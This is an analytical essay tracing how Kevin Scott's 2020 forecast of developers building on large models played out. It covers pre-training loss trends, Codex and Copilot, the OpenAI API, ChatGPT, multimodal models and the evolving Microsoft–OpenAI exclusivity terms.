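The best evidence on pre-training itself came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post on AI progress and safety. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. The measure is log-perplexity, the same average of −log *p* that pre-training lowers, using natural logarithms. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The typical probability a model gave to the right token therefore rose by about 2 per cent a year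 in the first period and 17 per cent a year in the second (*e*^0.156 ≈ 1.17).

The slow period is the critics' strongest evidence. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 but differed little from it in pre-training, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from later training and the shift to reasoning. In the middle of that period, Scott told developers that the industry was "nowhere near the point of diminishing marginal returns" from more computing. He also showed them Phi-3, a Microsoft model small enough to run on a phone, which could answer a prompt about as well as ChatGPT had at its launch in 2022. He still recommended the largest models to anyone who needed the best quality.

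Another explanation for the slow period is that OpenAI was not making its pre-training runs much larger. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied its accumulated research all at once. On this view, the acceleration of 2026 is mostly catching up. GPT-4.5, the exception in OpenAI's record, fits the argument fairly well, because it was a larger model from the slow period and had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5.

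The record has weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though the blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper and later co-founded Anthropic, replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. But Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

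Loss can also fall for reasons other than the size of the system. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/30,000 of what GPT-3 used, so the figures may not hold for the biggest models. Cotra and Denain also note that standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown, so an acceleration suggests that something besides size changed in 2026.

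The critics' 2020 prediction was wrong, since companies expanded hardware and data by orders of magnitude and got far stronger models. The remaining objection is that size alone explains much less of the progress than its supporters once thought. Altman had called larger systems only "an important component", and that modest wording has held up well. Pachocki makes a stronger claim, that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pre-training. Ivanov's estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* partly supports both sides. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same pre-training loss still improved about half as fast as the best such models did overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models.

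Reinforcement learning also runs on large clusters, so a company can need a bigger machine even if it does no more pre-training. It is hard to tell how much of the recent gain in pre-training came from bigger machines, because OpenAI plotted its losses against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took these results as proof that pre-training still works, but wanted to see the losses plotted against the computing used for each model.

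## From a code-writing demonstration to models that developers build on

During Scott's talk at Build in May 2020, Altman showed developers a language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on code from GitHub, Microsoft's website for storing and sharing programs. The user typed the name of a function (a reusable piece of a program) and a comment describing what it should do, and the model wrote the rest in Python. This was the first public example of what developers might do with the platform Scott was predicting.

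The training method was still next-token prediction. In public code, a comment usually comes just before the code it describes, so working code is a likely continuation of a clear comment. In the sketch below, which is not from the talk, the user writes the first two lines of each function and the model writes the rest.

```
def line_items(order):
    """Return the items in an order."""
    return order.items

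def print_receipt(order):
    """Print a receipt for an order."""
    for item in line_items(order):
        print(item.name, item.price)
```

The second function calls the first. The model can write this call because its input includes the earlier code. This reuse impressed some programmers more than the code itself. In *Did anyone see the OpenAI code generation demo*, an online discussion that v started that week, one participant pointed out that the model could work with "verbs the user themselves defined".

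Others in the discussion were unimpressed. One, who was building a rival tool, said the examples were simple enough to find with a web search, and that writing code was a small part of the work compared with design, security and deployment. He offered to bet that the demonstration was "mostly faked". Another programmer, who knew people at OpenAI, thought that very unlikely. A commenter on the blog post *OpenAI code generation breakthrough* (dmm, 2020) suspected that the team had tried many examples and shown the few that worked. The blogger replied that Altman had a reputation to lose and that the system would probably be ready for real use quite soon. VentureBeat's columnist called the demonstration "incredible to see" but "not terribly practical".

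The most serious objection was that generated code is hard to check. A participant in the discussion argued that verifying it is much like debugging a stranger's program without the stranger there to help, and that even an 80 per cent success rate on single expressions would produce a lot of bugs. If errors are independent, a function with ten such expressions would be entirely correct only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

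### An API without an obvious product

OpenAI released its first commercial product, an API, on 11 June 2020, three weeks after the talk. Fortune (2020) described it as a way for other companies to create apps that understand human language. The API let a developer's program send text to a model on someone else's computers and get text back. Developers didn't need a supercomputer or a copy of the model, so the API was the first real version of the platform in Scott's sense.

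In a 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman recalled that OpenAI could not think of a product to make with GPT-3 and needed a great deal of money to train GPT-4. He had noticed at Y Combinator that offering an API usually worked out somehow, so OpenAI released one and hoped that somebody else would find something to build.

For a while, few people built on GPT-3. The only real businesses Altman could remember from that period sold automated copywriting. Reliability was part of the problem. In July 2020 Willison (2020) quoted the developer Max Woolf, who found 30 to 40 per cent of his generated tweets funny enough to use, up from 5 to 10 per cent with GPT-2. Woolf pointed out that a failure rate of 60 to 70 per cent still ruled out most products. By the time of GPT-3.5, in 2022, Altman counted perhaps eight kinds of business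 that the API could support.

His account supports Scott's reasoning for the forecast, that the maker of a general model cannot foresee its uses and should let others look for them. It also shows that demand was low in the first two years.

### From GPT-3 to GitHub Copilot

In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, but only Microsoft could build the underlying code into its own products. The first result came in May 2021, and Microsoft's *From conversation to code* describes it. Power Apps, a tool for making business software with little programming, gained a feature that turned plain English into formulas. A user could ask for the ten most recent orders with "stroller" in the product name and get this:

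```
FirstN(Sort(Search('BC Orders', "stroller", "aib_productname"), 'Purchase Date', Descending), 10)
```

Microsoft's engineers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for the purpose, as the company in 2020 had expected customers to do. The feature offered several formulas, and the user had to check them and pick one, possibly without knowing how to read them. Eric Boyd of Azure acknowledged that it had been unclear whether anyone could run such a large model cheaply enough for ordinary business use.

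AI models still had limited programming ability. WIRED reported that month that the best model in one recent test solved only 14 per cent of introductory problems.

GitHub Copilot followed on 29 June 2021. It worked inside a programmer's editor and suggested whole lines or functions, much as Altman's demonstration had. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive, said his team had spent the past year building it with OpenAI (mjtsai, 2021, *GitHub Copilot*), so the work began around the time of the Build talk. Scott later told Greylock, a venture capital firm, that even people at Microsoft who saw the early evidence had said "this is impossible".

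Copilot ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained on billions of lines of public code. A month after Copilot's release, OpenAI offered Codex to other developers through its API. Codex could process 14 kilobytes of Python at once, compared with 4 for GPT-3, so it could use more of the existing program when adding code.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI tested Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems, each with a function name, a description and tests that the finished function must pass. Codex solved 28.8 per cent on its first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one passing solution for about 70 per cent of them. If every problem had been equally hard, a success rate of 28.8 per cent would have made at least one success in 100 attempts almost certain, so some problems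 must have been easy for Codex and others nearly impossible. The higher score also depended on having tests to identify a correct attempt, and working programmers often have no such tests.

Programmers used Copilot anyway. In May 2022 Microsoft reported that Copilot was suggesting about 35 per cent of the code that tens of thousands of regular users in its trial wrote in popular languages. A few months later Scott put the figure at more than 40 per cent. Both figures come from people who had chosen to keep using the tool, so they probably overstate its value to programmers in general, but they are still strong evidence that the demonstration was not a trick.

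By then Microsoft was also selling OpenAI's models to cloud customers through the Azure OpenAI Service, which it had introduced in November 2021. That kept its 2020 promise to offer large models through Azure.

### The chatbot and the coding agents

A consumer application, ChatGPT, made large models famous. OpenAI had given developers a web page, the Playground, where they could try GPT-3 by typing to it. Altman recalled that the model "was terrible at chat" but that people loved talking to it anyway. OpenAI trained a later model on human feedback to make it better at conversation, and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

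Microsoft's 2020 announcement mentioned "conversational bots" only in a list of language tasks. Altman came closer to anticipating ChatGPT that February with his prediction about conversation, but neither he nor Microsoft predicted that the model's maker would release an application that drew more people than anything outside developers built. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users by May 2025 and 1.2 billion by September 2026.

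Copilot at first completed a few lines of code at a time. In 2025 OpenAI reused the name Codex for an agent, a system that takes an instruction, edits several files, runs the program, reads the errors and tries again. Anthropic released a competing agent, Claude Code, the same year. Running the code solves part of the problem of checking it, because the agent can find its own mistakes, but only those that cause an error or fail a test.

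OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had 1.6 million weekly users in February 2026, more than three times as many as at the start of the year, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). By the end of September, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 35 million, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), from the Chinese news site 新浪网. Because the later figure includes ChatGPT Work, the increase doesn't measure growth in coding alone.

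### Millions of developers

By 2025 Scott's forecast had come true even in its strong reading, with millions of developers building on large models. At its conference that October, OpenAI said four million developers had built with its models. That figure excludes developers who built only on a competitor's model or on one they had downloaded. The far larger numbers for ChatGPT and Codex are weaker evidence, because someone using Codex to write an ordinary program is using an application rather than building on a model. The same caution applies to the 2.5 million businesses that OpenAI counted as users of its products in September 2026.

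OpenAI's revenue shows that people will pay, but the total does not separate developers from consumers either. Its quarterly revenue first passed $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about 50 per cent from the previous quarter, according to Webrazzi's *OpenAI'ın üç aylık geliri ilk kez 10 milyar doları aştı* (2026). At Altman's 2025 interview, an audience member pointed out that most of the company's revenue came from consumer subscriptions and asked why it would keep the API. Altman answered that he hoped the two would merge, letting people sign in to other companies' services with their OpenAI account.

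OpenAI has since started to do this. At its September 2026 conference, it introduced a way to use a ChatGPT subscription inside the products of 16 partners and let developers turn plug-ins into full applications within ChatGPT, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). OpenAI told developers in *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026) that they could reach all 1.2 billion users this way. Scott had compared a large model to a personal computer, but this arrangement is closer to an app store, where the platform's owner also controls access to customers.

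The gain to developers is harder to determine. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Sceptics in 2020 doubted that a model could write more than simple functions, and this figure settles that question for at least one large software company. The figure does not measure how much more useful software the company produced. In 2025, Altman objected to such counts, calling lines of code an "insane way" to measure AI's contribution.

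Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If both figures held for the same group of programmers, each release would involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3). Some of the extra work may have gone into better or larger releases, but the gap also fits the 2020 sceptics' argument that typing code was never the slow part.

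Business results are less impressive still. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent. The survey asked about all uses of AI, so it only loosely tests Scott's forecast that developers would do "interesting and creative things" with large models. He could be right even if most of the developers' employers saw no profit from that work.

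### Models that combine text and images

Scott also predicted that combining language and vision would bring applications that were hard to imagine in 2020. The first good evidence came within eight months, when OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021. DALL-E produced pictures from written descriptions, and its method directly extended GPT-3's. A separate network learned to represent an image as a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, each chosen from a fixed set of 8,192. OpenAI then trained a Transformer on sequences of up to 256 text tokens followed by the 1,024 image tokens. To draw a picture, the model predicted the image tokens one at a time, just as GPT-3 predicted words. A later version of DALL-E became OpenAI's first consumer product, before ChatGPT.

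GPT-4, released in March 2023, could take images as input. In OpenAI's demonstration, it turned a photograph of a hand-drawn website sketch into working code. Microsoft had added a similar feature to Power Apps in May 2022, which converted drawings into simple applications. That feature used image recognition to find buttons and text boxes and match them to parts of an app, whereas GPT-4 was a general model.

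Agents that operate a computer may be the best example. Such an agent typically receives a picture of the screen, works out what is on it, and decides where to click or what to type. OpenAI added this ability to its API for agents in September 2026. Operating a computer requires both vision and language and goes far beyond captioning and image search, so Scott's vague prediction held up.

### Rivals, open models and the Turing promise

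In 2020 Microsoft promised to open-source its Turing models, along with recipes for training them. On the most natural reading of that promise, Microsoft did not keep it. The company published a good deal of training software but seems never to have released Turing-NLG for public download. In October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced a far larger successor, the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing, and did not release it publicly either. The open models Microsoft later became known for, such as Phi-3, belonged to a different family.

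OpenAI's success probably explains part of this. By Build 2021 a Microsoft product manager was calling GPT-3 the most powerful language model on the market, and the company had an exclusive licence to it. Microsoft therefore had less reason to build a community of developers around Turing.

Others released open models instead. As early as May 2021, GPT-Neo, a freely available model a tiny fraction of GPT-3's size, outperformed GPT-3 on a new test of Python programming because its training data included code from GitHub. The result counted against the idea that developers would have to rent the largest models from a few companies, although GPT-3 had not been trained specifically for code. Scott himself told Greylock in 2022 that a small custom model would sometimes be the better choice, but that developers should try a big general one first.

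He also said in that interview that the world did not need "15 or 20 platforms", and that a few would be good for competition. That describes 2026 fairly well, although OpenAI no longer leads in everything. Palazzolo, in *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up*, judged that OpenAI's 2026 developer conference was an attempt to catch up. Microsoft has diversified by investing in Anthropic and the French company Mistral, and its stake in Anthropic brought a gain of $3.2 billion in one quarter, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). In June 2026 Microsoft released seven models of its own, and Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, noted that the company was now free to compete directly with OpenAI.

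### The end of exclusivity

Microsoft built the 2020 machine exclusively for OpenAI, and for years OpenAI's models were nearly exclusive to Microsoft's cloud in return. They have loosened the arrangement twice. OpenAI (2025) set out the first revision on 28 October, and OpenAI (2026) announced the second on 27 April. Several of the 2025 terms depended on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level of broad human-like ability, and an independent panel would have to verify that it had arrived.

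| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell API access | Azure only, until AGI, except to US national security customers | Any cloud, though products normally ship first on Azure |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |
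| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Continues | Ends |

The 2025 deal also gave Microsoft a stake of roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion, and committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI said the exclusivity would last until AGI, and Microsoft told investors it would last "until AGI or through 2030", but it ended after six months.

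Competition for computing power and customers had already weakened Microsoft's exclusive arrangement with OpenAI. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, pointed out that OpenAI had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds before the April change. Amazon had also announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) credited the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models with helping Azure's sales early in the AI boom. But exclusivity also meant that developers who wanted to use those models in a cloud service were tied to Azure. By September, OpenAI was offering agents through Amazon's cloud as well.

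Microsoft's AI revenue still depends heavily on OpenAI, for which it built the first machine. It earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about twice the $11.9 billion it had invested by then, according to 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*. Much of that revenue was payment for OpenAI's computing. Microsoft had not published its total AI revenue for the year, so Bloomberg estimated it by assuming that the business kept growing at 123 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. That gives a total of about $34 billion, of which OpenAI's share is roughly 70 per cent.

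The dependence has grown since. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was only slightly more than $10 billion, and it could pay Microsoft that much because investors were covering its other costs, with $110 billion of new investment announced in February alone. Millions of developers build on large models, as Scott predicted, but the largest part of Microsoft's AI business is still supplying computers to OpenAI.
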